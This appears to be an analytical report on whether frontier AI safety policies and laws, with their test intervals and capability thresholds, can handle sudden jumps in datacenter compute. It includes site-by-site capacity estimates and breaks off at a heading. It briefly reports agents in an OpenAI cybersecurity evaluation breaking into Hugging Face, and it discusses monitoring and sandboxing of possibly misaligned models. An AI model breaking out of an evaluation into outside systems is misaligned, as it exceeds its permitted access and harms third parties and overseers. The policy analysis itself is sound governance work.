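# Can capability-threshold safety policies handle sudden jumps in datacenter capacity?

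## Capability thresholds, test schedules and effective compute

A frontier safety policy is a published commitment by an AI developer to test its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and to add safeguards once a model has them. METR, an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), into effect that September. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies began as voluntary documents, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws based partly on such frameworks.

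Developers run the tests at set points, but their computing capacity grows in large blocks as new datacenters open. Within weeks, a developer may be able to put several times as much computation into a model as before. If a model becomes dangerous between two tests, the developer will add safeguards only after the danger has appeared.

### The if-then form

Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its policy as one of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous ability, then the developer must have certain safeguards in place. The "if" half is a *capability threshold*, a described level of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards.

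One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic commits to several protections for models at that level. Classifiers (separate AI models that screen conversations) block dangerous content, with exemptions only for trusted users. Staff and outside testers continually search for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse. Security controls guard the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run it without its maker's protections.

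OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar threshold, labelled "High". A model reaches this threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 would. A model that merely repeats a textbook therefore does not qualify.

Both thresholds describe what people could do in the world, rather than a score on a test. A *dangerous-capability test* evaluates whether a model has reached, or is near, a capability threshold, but the evidence is less clear-cut than the if-then form suggests. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. As a precaution, it activated the stronger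 safeguards in May 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, required staff to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. In practice, then, a commitment that applies if a model crosses a threshold often also applies if the company cannot rule that out.

The weapons threshold is a useful example because it is well documented, but leading developers already act as if their models have crossed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models it covers as High in biological and chemical risk. The thresholds still ahead concern greater abilities, such as automating AI research or replacing the few world-class specialists a team would need to design a novel weapon. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, a then unreleased model, OpenAI announced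 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out hacking abilities at this higher level, which it calls "critical".

At the upper levels, the "then" half can be a *stop rule*, a commitment not to start or continue a training run until a stated condition is met. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that if a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies.

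### How developers make and use a model

Training a large AI model begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. This can take months on many thousands of chips. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called *checkpoints*. Each checkpoint is a working model, so staff can test it while training continues.

Post-training comes next and includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. OpenAI trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on "chains of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. A developer can repeat this stage on a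 model whose pretraining finished long ago. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI justified automating more of its testing by explaining that it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs".

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, usually before public release but sometimes without it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies some internal uses as high-risk, including building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. *Release* comes last, through an app, paid access for other software, or published weights that anyone can download.

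A model can become dangerous well before that final stage. Anthropic (2023) separated the risks of using a model from those of possessing one, which begin once there are weights to steal. It also counted a model as over the threshold if it was dangerous at any stage of training, including before it had been trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Training compute and effective compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It rises when a developer uses more or faster chips, or runs them longer. The research group Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Longer runs add compute gradually, but a new datacenter can produce a *compute step*, which is a several-fold rise, within weeks or a few months, in the compute one developer can put into a single training run or other use. For example, the developer may use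 the new capacity to run many more copies of an existing model on a problem, without training a new one.

Counting operations alone understates progress, because better algorithms, cleaner data and improved training methods let a model reach the same ability with less computation. *Effective compute* corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it the same way. If a developer trains a new model with 3 times the compute of the old one, using methods that are 3 times as efficient, the new model has 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute. The developer would have needed 9 times the old model's training compute to match it with the old methods.

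Anthropic's current policy uses these same figures and adds a calculation for progress at double the normal rate. If a normal year brings 9-fold progress, a year at double the rate brings about 81-fold progress (9 × 9), because the second year's worth of progress multiplies the first.

A developer can count operations but has to infer efficiency from the model's performance. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would have gained from K times the training compute. It called measuring this an open research question. It had no measure for gains from fine-tuning and better prompting, so it used elapsed months instead. A test schedule may therefore set one interval in compute and another in months.

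Researchers dispute how fast efficiency improves. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the standard estimate, about 3 times a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, with a new one of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. With hardware held fixed, a fourfold rise in effective compute would take roughly fifteen months at the old rate and four to six months at the new ones. The comparison is loose because the higher figures include post-training and track how little compute later models need to reach a given level of ability, which may differ from the speed at which the best models improve.

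### Why developers test at intervals

Since checkpoints are working models, a developer could in principle test every one. Cost is the main obstacle, and most of it comes from *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and extra training used to bring out a model's full ability in a test. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will fail a biology test however capable it is. Testers therefore need a version that rarely refuses, and they must give it good tools and often train it further on the kind of task being tested. Even then, they may miss some of its abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

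Testing a model takes weeks of staff work. In 2023 Anthropic said it spaced out its tests because models come in discrete sizes, testing one mid-training takes effort, and serious evaluation is slow, since it will probably require fine-tuning. Tests may also underestimate a half-trained model's abilities, because the model has not yet had the later training that would bring them out. The 2025 version of the policy allowed about a month for a full round of testing and the decision that followed.

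Tests that involve people are slower still. OpenAI divides its evaluations into automated ones, which it can run on every covered model before deployment, and "deep dives" such as expert probing or laboratory studies. The automated evaluations measure proxies for the capability of concern, and the deep dives check whether those proxies are valid. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to clarify the biological risk and reported that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

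More frequent testing can also be less thorough. Anthropic first required a round of tests every three months, then lengthened the interval to six months in 2024. According to the change log in its current policy, the shorter cycle had pushed teams to favor "conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing".

The result is a *test interval*, the time or growth in compute that a policy allows between rounds of tests. Because a model can improve during the interval, a policy needs a *safety buffer*, a distance deliberately left between the alert threshold and the capability threshold. The *alert threshold* is the test score that signals a model may reach the capability threshold before the next test. Google sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the capability thresholds they guard, and considers expert judgement alongside scores. In its first framework, in 2024,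 Google DeepMind justified the buffer by the gap between rounds of evaluation.

Anthropic's first policy set a test at every fourfold rise in effective compute and a sixfold buffer. A model that narrowly avoids triggering the alarm in one test is about six times below the threshold, measured in effective compute. By the next test, its effective compute has risen fourfold to two-thirds of the threshold, so it triggers the alarm in time. This works only if the buffer really is sixfold and nobody trains past the fourfold mark without testing. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large one should be.

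### The argument in four premises

The worry about sudden growth in datacenter capacity can now take the form of an argument.

1. Frontier safety policies have developers test their models at intervals of time or compute.
2. New capacity can raise a developer's compute by more than an interval allows for.
3. Dangerous capability can rise enough with that compute to pass a capability threshold.
4. The crossing can do harm, or expose people to it, before the next test.

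Therefore the schedule can fail: a developer can keep to every date and still be without the safeguards when the danger comes.

Each premise needs different evidence. Policies and laws set out what the test schedules require. Whether capacity outruns those schedules depends on how quickly a developer can use a new datacenter for a larger training run. The link between compute and dangerous ability is an empirical question about AI models. It need not involve a sudden leap in ability, because a model that starts just under a threshold may need only ordinary improvement to pass it. Harm before the next test could come from release, stolen weights or internal deployment.

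The conclusion claims only that failure is possible, but even that requires the last three premises to come true in the same episode. Because each premise says only that something "can" happen, this condition is left unstated. For example, a fivefold compute step that arrives while a developer's models are far below every threshold fits the second premise but does not make the test schedule fail.

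## When published policies and laws require a test

The argument's first premise, that developers test at intervals of time or compute, fit the leading policies well in 2024 but fits them less well now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each began with a test interval set at a fixed multiple of effective compute, and all three have since dropped it.

A policy or law can require a new test each time training compute grows by a set multiple, or after a set period of time. If tests are tied to compute, a sudden rise in datacenter capacity brings the next one forward. This works as long as dangerous capabilities don't grow too much within a single multiple and staff actually test when the run reaches it. A sudden rise in capacity need not break these conditions, although it gives staff less time to meet them. Tests tied to the calendar stay on the same schedule, so they protect people only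 if progress per month stays fairly steady, and a sudden rise in capacity directly breaks that condition.

### Anthropic's intervals since 2023

Version 1 of Anthropic's policy required staff to test models both after every fourfold jump in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training", and every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The compute trigger was based on the model's measured performance, such as its cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

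Anthropic acknowledged that a model might overshoot a capability threshold during training. It made the sixfold safety buffer larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue while staff ran them. If a model passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would consider whether to delete them. The company would then change the policy, perhaps by testing more often. For more dangerous models, it thought it might need a test at every doubling.

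The scheme did depend on a smooth relation between compute and ability. A sixfold buffer is only useful if staff can predict what a model will be able to do with six times the effective compute. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic reported that staff had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish that buffer, because current techniques could not give confident predictions. They had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The company thought this posed minimal risk "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", which is the plainest statement of the smoothness assumption in any of these documents. It added that it might need quantitative predictions later. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations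 of its case that misaligned models (ones with goals their developers did not intend) pose little risk.

The same 2024 review recorded that one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline because teams had used the time to improve their elicitation. A three-day delay hardly matters when progress is steady, but the episode shows how a calendar deadline can conflict with thorough testing.

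Version 2, which took effect that month, kept the fourfold multiple alongside the new six-month interval and split testing into two stages. In a preliminary assessment, staff would check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. Anthropic defined this as at least a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. A model that met neither criterion needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided otherwise.

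Critics objected that Anthropic promised to test models "routinely" without giving a date by which a preliminary assessment had to happen. The fourfold and six-month marks defined what would count as a notable change, but not how often staff had to check for one. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already amounted to a full assessment at least every six months. The critics accepted that this was the intention but said the text did not commit the company to it. Version 1 had implied a deadline for completing each round, whereas version 2 at most implied a date for starting one, with a decision to follow "ideally" within about a month.

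The critics had the better reading of the text. The difference in timing is probably a matter of weeks, but the difference in compute could be larger, because a developer with new capacity may go well past the fourfold mark before anyone runs the routine check.

Version 2 did contain two tools for dealing with a sudden jump in compute. In each full assessment, staff had to informally forecast how further training and elicitation would change the results before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. Someone who knew that a large datacenter was about to open could have used both tools, but because the forecast was informal and the limit was optional, the protection depended on that person noticing the problem.

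### The current Anthropic policy

Anthropic's current policy does not set a compute multiple for testing. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in advance which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. The policy is now organised around arguments that the risk is acceptable, and some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

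Under this version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has to fit its testing around that schedule. The report covers every public model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. It must include any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each model, the company describes the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is justified.

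Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner in two cases. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that a model deployed internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and it must then publish within 30 days.

The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. Staff could use a model trained on a new datacenter for weeks before the 30 days start. The rule for internal models also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. If a new model's only dangerous advance were in biology, Anthropic would not have to do the 30-day analysis, although it would have to do an analysis on release. Leaving these weapons out makes sense if the main worry is misuse by the public, who cannot reach an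 internal model, but less sense if the worry is theft of the weights.

Even when reports are published every six months, the gap before one has to cover a new model can be longer. A Risk Report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic begins using a significantly riskier model internally the day after one report's coverage date, and publishes the next report six months after that one, about seven months pass before a scheduled report has to include the model. Until July 2026, the coverage date was the publication date. Anthropic moved it so that staff could write more thorough reports without having to work in last-minute changes. The company made the same trade of frequency for quality in 2024.

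If the company recognises the greater risk early, the 30-day rule requires an analysis sooner. If it never does, no Risk Report has to include the model until its public release, though other checks may well come first. Each Risk Report must cover decisions to deploy riskier models internally since the previous one, and Anthropic has a separate review process before internal deployment. A review at that point suits a compute step better than one scheduled by calendar, because it happens when the new model is ready, however quickly the company trained it.

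### When faster progress counts as a threshold

A capability threshold can also include assumptions about growth. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is based partly on the speed of progress, so the company has had to decide whether faster progress from a new datacenter should count toward it.

In version 2, the upper level was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which Anthropic put at roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute in one year. Version 3.0 changed this to the ability to compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers could not tell whether that meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities.

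Under version 3.4, a developer's models can meet the threshold by either of two tests. They meet the replacement test if they could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The acceleration test has two conditions:

- The company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect, and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
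- It is plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automating research or engineering, "as opposed to other factors, such as increased headcount, compute, or general productivity".

The second condition concerns what caused the acceleration, and a new datacenter alone would not satisfy it. In the company's example, a normal year brings 9-fold progress (3 × 3), and a year at double the rate brings 81-fold. If a huge new site raised compute 27-fold in a year while efficiency improved 3-fold as usual, progress would also be 81-fold (27 × 3). But all of the extra progress would have come from chips, so the model would not meet the acceleration test.

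If compute and efficiency each rose 9-fold, and AI agents had discovered the better methods, the total would again be 81-fold. Compute and automation would each have contributed an extra factor of 3, so each would account for half of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic would have to judge whether half counts as "substantially."

The exclusion follows from the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of a loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. A datacenter gives a large but one-time boost. For the same reason, under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

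Attribution will be hardest just after a datacenter opens. The same chips can train a larger model, run more AI researchers and carry out more of the experiments those researchers propose. A jump in progress would have several causes, and Anthropic would have little history to help separate them. The low standard of proof helps, since automation only has to be a plausible cause. The replacement test and the weapons thresholds have no attribution clause. A model that can do the work of a rare weapons specialist has crossed a weapons threshold, whether the ability came from better methods or more hardware.

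OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a similar measure but handles one-off jumps differently. One sign of its Critical level for self-improvement is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Requiring a sustained pace would filter out a brief surge from a single datacenter. It would also delay a Critical finding by several months if the surge lasted, although OpenAI pairs this sign with an earlier one, a research agent better than any human scientist.

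### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

OpenAI chose the shortest interval of the three developers that set compute intervals. In the December 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework, it committed to evaluating models before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included evaluating them after every increase of more than twofold in effective compute and every major algorithmic breakthrough. A run with 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor would pass four doublings, compared with two fourfold increases under Anthropic's rule.

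OpenAI removed the multiple in April 2025. Its framework now applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This includes frontier models that the company plans to release, agents that significantly advance the frontier even if only staff use them, and minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable. OpenAI relies on automated tests that it can run often, but it does not commit to testing after a set number of months or a set increase in compute.

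The 2025 version suits a company that improves its models continually, because a small update can matter more than a doubling of compute. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know what OpenAI's staff considered plausible, whereas under the beta version they could work out that OpenAI had to run a test from the size of two training runs. The change makes little difference for releases, since OpenAI tests every frontier model it releases. For an internal model in the first weeks after a jump in compute, someone has to suspect a significant advance before the framework clearly applies.

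OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two events that had raised the company's concern. There was evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and in July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither event involved a public release, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late for both. According to Constantin, the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. The compute it needs will grow with the capacity it covers.

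OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges the company's safeguards by stage. The company contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely before and during internal deployment, and adds protections against misuse at scale for external deployment. These safeguards do not depend on how fast compute grows, because staff apply them to each new model whether it used 10% more compute than the last one or 10 times as much. They are weaker during a long stage such as pretraining, when a model may change a great deal between the first day and the last.

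Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had the widest compute interval between tests. The company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate safety buffer but didn't give its size. By Anthropic's reasoning, a sixfold interval would need a buffer of at least sixfold.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced those figures with a plan to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. The plan also accounts for accelerating growth by letting the company test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the safety buffer has become too small. No other policy covered here addresses this problem as directly.

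The clause works well if progress accelerates over several rounds of tests. A sudden jump in compute is harder to handle, because the first model trained on the new hardware may be the first evidence that the rate of progress has changed. The company could avoid this problem by treating planned compute as evidence about that rate, which the clause allows. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added tracked capability levels to the existing critical ones. The extra levels can give staff more warning as a model improves, but they describe abilities and don't set test dates.

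xAI and Meta put no compute multiple in their 2025 frameworks. One of xAI's conditions for deployment is that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. This measures whether safeguards hold, and a much more capable model could still pass. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about, then decides whether to continue development or release. Both companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, under which developers assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They are free to decide when that is appropriate.

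### Legal triggers in Europe and the United States

The three laws that GovAI links to these frameworks use compute mainly to decide which models they cover. Once a model exceeds the compute threshold, another fivefold increase in compute does not by itself trigger another test.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble notes that developers can learn this early because they plan large training runs and allocate the compute in advance. The same reasoning applies to a compute step, which may look sudden in a chart of training compute even though the people who booked the chips knew about it beforehand.

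Companies can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and lighter tests throughout its life at trigger points that they define and justify. The Code's examples of what can define a trigger point are time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses while working on a task) and affordances (the tools and permissions a model has). The inclusion of inference compute matters because a developer can use a new datacenter to run an existing model for longer, with no training run to trigger a test.

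The Code also lists a material change in capability from extra inference compute as a possible reason to update a model's safety report. Signatories generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. The developer still chooses the important numbers. A company that defines a trigger point as a doubling of available compute could cover a compute step almost perfectly, but one that chooses dates six months apart could miss it.

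California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess capability thresholds and manage risks from internal use. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

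That quarterly summary is unusual because it covers models the developer has not released publicly. But it follows a fixed schedule, so a developer that multiplies its compute the week after sending one summary could wait nearly three months before sending the next.

SB 53 also lets the state seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that replaces "every fourfold increase" with "regularly" in its framework removes a test interval that a court could enforce. However, the enforceable document may not be the company's well-known policy. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions and requirements in separate compliance frameworks and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

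New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Under the New York act, developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. The act doesn't specify how much compute can grow before tests must be repeated.

The US once had a federal reporting rule based on computing capacity. Under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, companies had to tell the government about any large computing cluster they acquired or developed, including its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the rule covered machines in a single datacenter, linked by fast networks, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision then common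 in training. Running at that maximum, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model, in under 12 days. The government would therefore have learned of a cluster that could produce such a model in a few weeks.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report each quarter on activities they planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. Companies had to share the results of any dangerous-capability tests on models above the threshold, and officials would have learned from the cluster reports when to expect the next cluster. The rule would not have required a test when a cluster opened.

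### A fivefold step under each rule

The table compares how the main rules apply when a developer opens a datacenter and begins a training run that will end with five times the effective compute of the last model it tested. The right-hand column lists what each rule requires before release.

| Rule | Trigger or interval | Effect of a fivefold step |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× effective compute; 3 months | Test at the 4× mark, during training |
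| Anthropic, 2024–25 | 4× or 6 months, with "routine" checks | Full test once a check finds the 4× gain |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months; 30 days after finding much greater internal risk | None unless the company finds much greater risk |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2× effective compute; major breakthrough | Tests after 2× and 4× |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Plausible chance that a deployment reaches a threshold | Depends on staff judgement |
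| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× effective compute; 3 months of fine-tuning progress | None from compute; the calendar still applies |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Regular tests; adjustable alert thresholds | Earlier test if staff think the buffer too small |
| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points set by the developer | Depends on the points chosen |
| California SB 53 | Internal-risk summary every 3 months or on another schedule | None until the next summary |
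| US order, 2023–25 | Cluster above 10^20 operations a second | Report on the cluster, no test |

Rules that set deadlines by the calendar depend most on smooth growth over time. They now include those for Anthropic's Risk Reports and California's summaries of internal risk. The older rules, which called for a test whenever compute grew by a set multiple, handled sudden growth better. Under Anthropic's first policy, a run that reached the fourfold mark in two weeks would have been due for a test at that point. But these rules depended on ability rising predictably with compute. A fixed multiple can also be too large, since a fivefold jump would fall short of Google DeepMind's sixfold interval.

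Google DeepMind's adjustable alert thresholds and the EU's trigger points can adapt to a sudden increase in compute, provided that someone anticipates it. OpenAI's 2025 framework and the xAI and Meta frameworks set no numerical interval between tests, so a developer cannot exceed one by scaling quickly. It could still test too late, but outsiders would have trouble showing that it had broken a promise.

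The first premise is therefore too strong. Developers test before release and at other times they choose, and several also schedule regular tests as a backstop. A sudden jump in compute is most likely to go untested during training or internal deployment, where the fixed multiples used to apply. Developers usually know months ahead when a datacenter will open, but none of the company policies in the table uses that date to trigger a test.

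## How new datacenter capacity becomes a larger training run

Construction records from 2024 to 2026 partly support the argument's second premise, that new capacity can outgrow a test interval. Large sites usually double over several months, and a doubling alone stays within most of the compute intervals that policies have used. To make one training run several times larger, a developer generally also has to take another step, such as giving that run a much larger share of its chips.

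### From power connection to the first full-scale job

Datacenter builders secure power, construct the buildings, install and connect the chips, and test the system until it can run one large job. Much of the public evidence on timing comes from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers combine these sources.

Construction takes the longest. At the sites Epoch AI followed, going from breaking ground to a gigawatt of power takes 1 to 3.6 years. Crusoe, the builder of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, started vertical construction of the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were operational, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. But builders can announce that a building is operational before it is. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*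 (2026) puts the second building's opening in late December 2025, because trucks and construction equipment were still around it in September.

Power supply often determines how quickly new datacenter capacity comes online. A 200-megawatt substation could supply those first two Abilene buildings, but a much larger substation for the other six was unfinished when the first building opened. The next two buildings did not begin operating until about May 2026.

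xAI, the developer of the Grok models and a part of SpaceX since February 2026, shortened the wait by generating its own electricity. Mobile generators reached its first site in Memphis, Colossus 1, in June 2024, and Cleanview dates the first powered cluster to that September. Even so, xAI has had to bring capacity into use in stages because power lagged behind its computing needs, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*.

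The fastest times on record come from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share offering. The company brought about 100,000 chips online at Colossus 1 in 122 days, inside an existing factory. At a second site, Colossus 2, the first cluster of 110,000 chips took 91 days and another 110,000 took 64 days. The prospectus gives two years as the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt site. But a prospectus is written to impress investors, and the 91 days seem to leave out early work on the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that workers began clearing land in February 2025 and that the first cluster was running in October, nearly eight months later. The 64 days still suggest how fast a company can add a block of chips once a site exists.

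Chips arrive in cabinets called racks, which each hold dozens of chips. Oracle delivered the first racks to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to fill a building there with about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units.

Engineers then wire the racks into a fast network so that thousands of chips can work on one model. They also run the machines at full load to make weak parts fail early, a step called burn-in. *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production*, from the cloud company CoreWeave, describes faults that appear only when many racks work together, so a hall full of racks that each work on their own may still be unable to run a large job.

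Companies rarely publish dates for networking and burn-in. From outside, these stages look like a gap between a finished building and a working one:

- At Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, one building had its roof and apparently all its mechanical equipment by mid-February 2026. In Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), it becomes operational in mid-June, four months later.
- At the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the first building's cooling and generators looked complete in September 2025. Microsoft announced that it was operational in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026).
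- At New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for Anthropic, the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) is five months from finished roof to operation. For the latest two buildings, the researchers added four months for commissioning and unfinished cooling.

The first full-scale job can come even later. Colossus 1 had 100,000 chips online in early September 2024. In mid-February 2025, when it had 200,000, xAI reported jobs running on more than 150,000 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

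Capacity can also fall after a site opens. Colossus 1 lost about a quarter of its estimated capacity in autumn 2025 while workers replaced its cooling system and finished a substation. It regained that capacity by November. At the sites Epoch AI covers, average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

### Capacity at six sites

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in thousands of *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024. IT power is the power the computers can draw, excluding cooling.

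| Site | Main user | Capacity at successive dates (thousands) | Latest IT power | Largest multiple in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | xAI, then Anthropic from mid-2026 | 25 (Aug 2024), 100 (Sep 2024), 200 (Feb 2025), 276 (Jul 2025) | 340 MW | 4× in three weeks |
| Colossus 2 | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 278 (Oct 2025), 556 (Apr 2026), 1,112 (Jun 2026), 1,475 (Nov 2026) | 1,246 MW | 2×, twice |
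| Abilene | OpenAI | 127 (Sep 2025), 255 (Dec 2025), 509 (May 2026), 764 (Sep 2026), 1,019 (Nov 2026) | 824 MW | 2×, twice |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 300 (Jun 2025), 471 (Dec 2025), 686 (Mar 2026), 818 (Oct 2026) | 1,037 MW | 1.6× |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 388 (Oct 2025), 769 (Jun 2026) | 636 MW | 2× |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 446 (Apr 2026); projected 889 (Feb 2027), 4,528 (May 2028) | 369 MW | 5×, projected |

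The largest completed increase in absolute terms was at Colossus 2, which added 556,000 H100-equivalents in the roughly ten weeks between the April and June entries. That is more than twice Abilene's largest single increase. The projected fivefold increase in Wisconsin will probably be more gradual than it looks. Epoch AI gives nine future buildings the same date because it applied one average construction time to all of them, and the other sites opened a few buildings at a time.

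The largest multiples come from sites that started small, so they are a poor guide to growth in a company's total capacity. Anthropic's Lake Mariner site grew fivefold on 31 October 2026, from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). But Anthropic already had 818,000 at New Carlisle and 276,000 at Colossus 1, so the additional 234,000 raised the three sites' combined capacity by only about 20%. The percentage increase for the whole company is lower because it also uses other sites.

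A developer's capacity can jump without new construction. In May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it had rented all of Colossus 1 and expected more than 220,000 chips within the month. Those chips were equivalent to up to 40% of its capacity at New Carlisle at the time. A developer that rents a working datacenter skips every stage described above except, perhaps, the last round of testing with its own software.

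### Total compute, a run's share and accumulated compute

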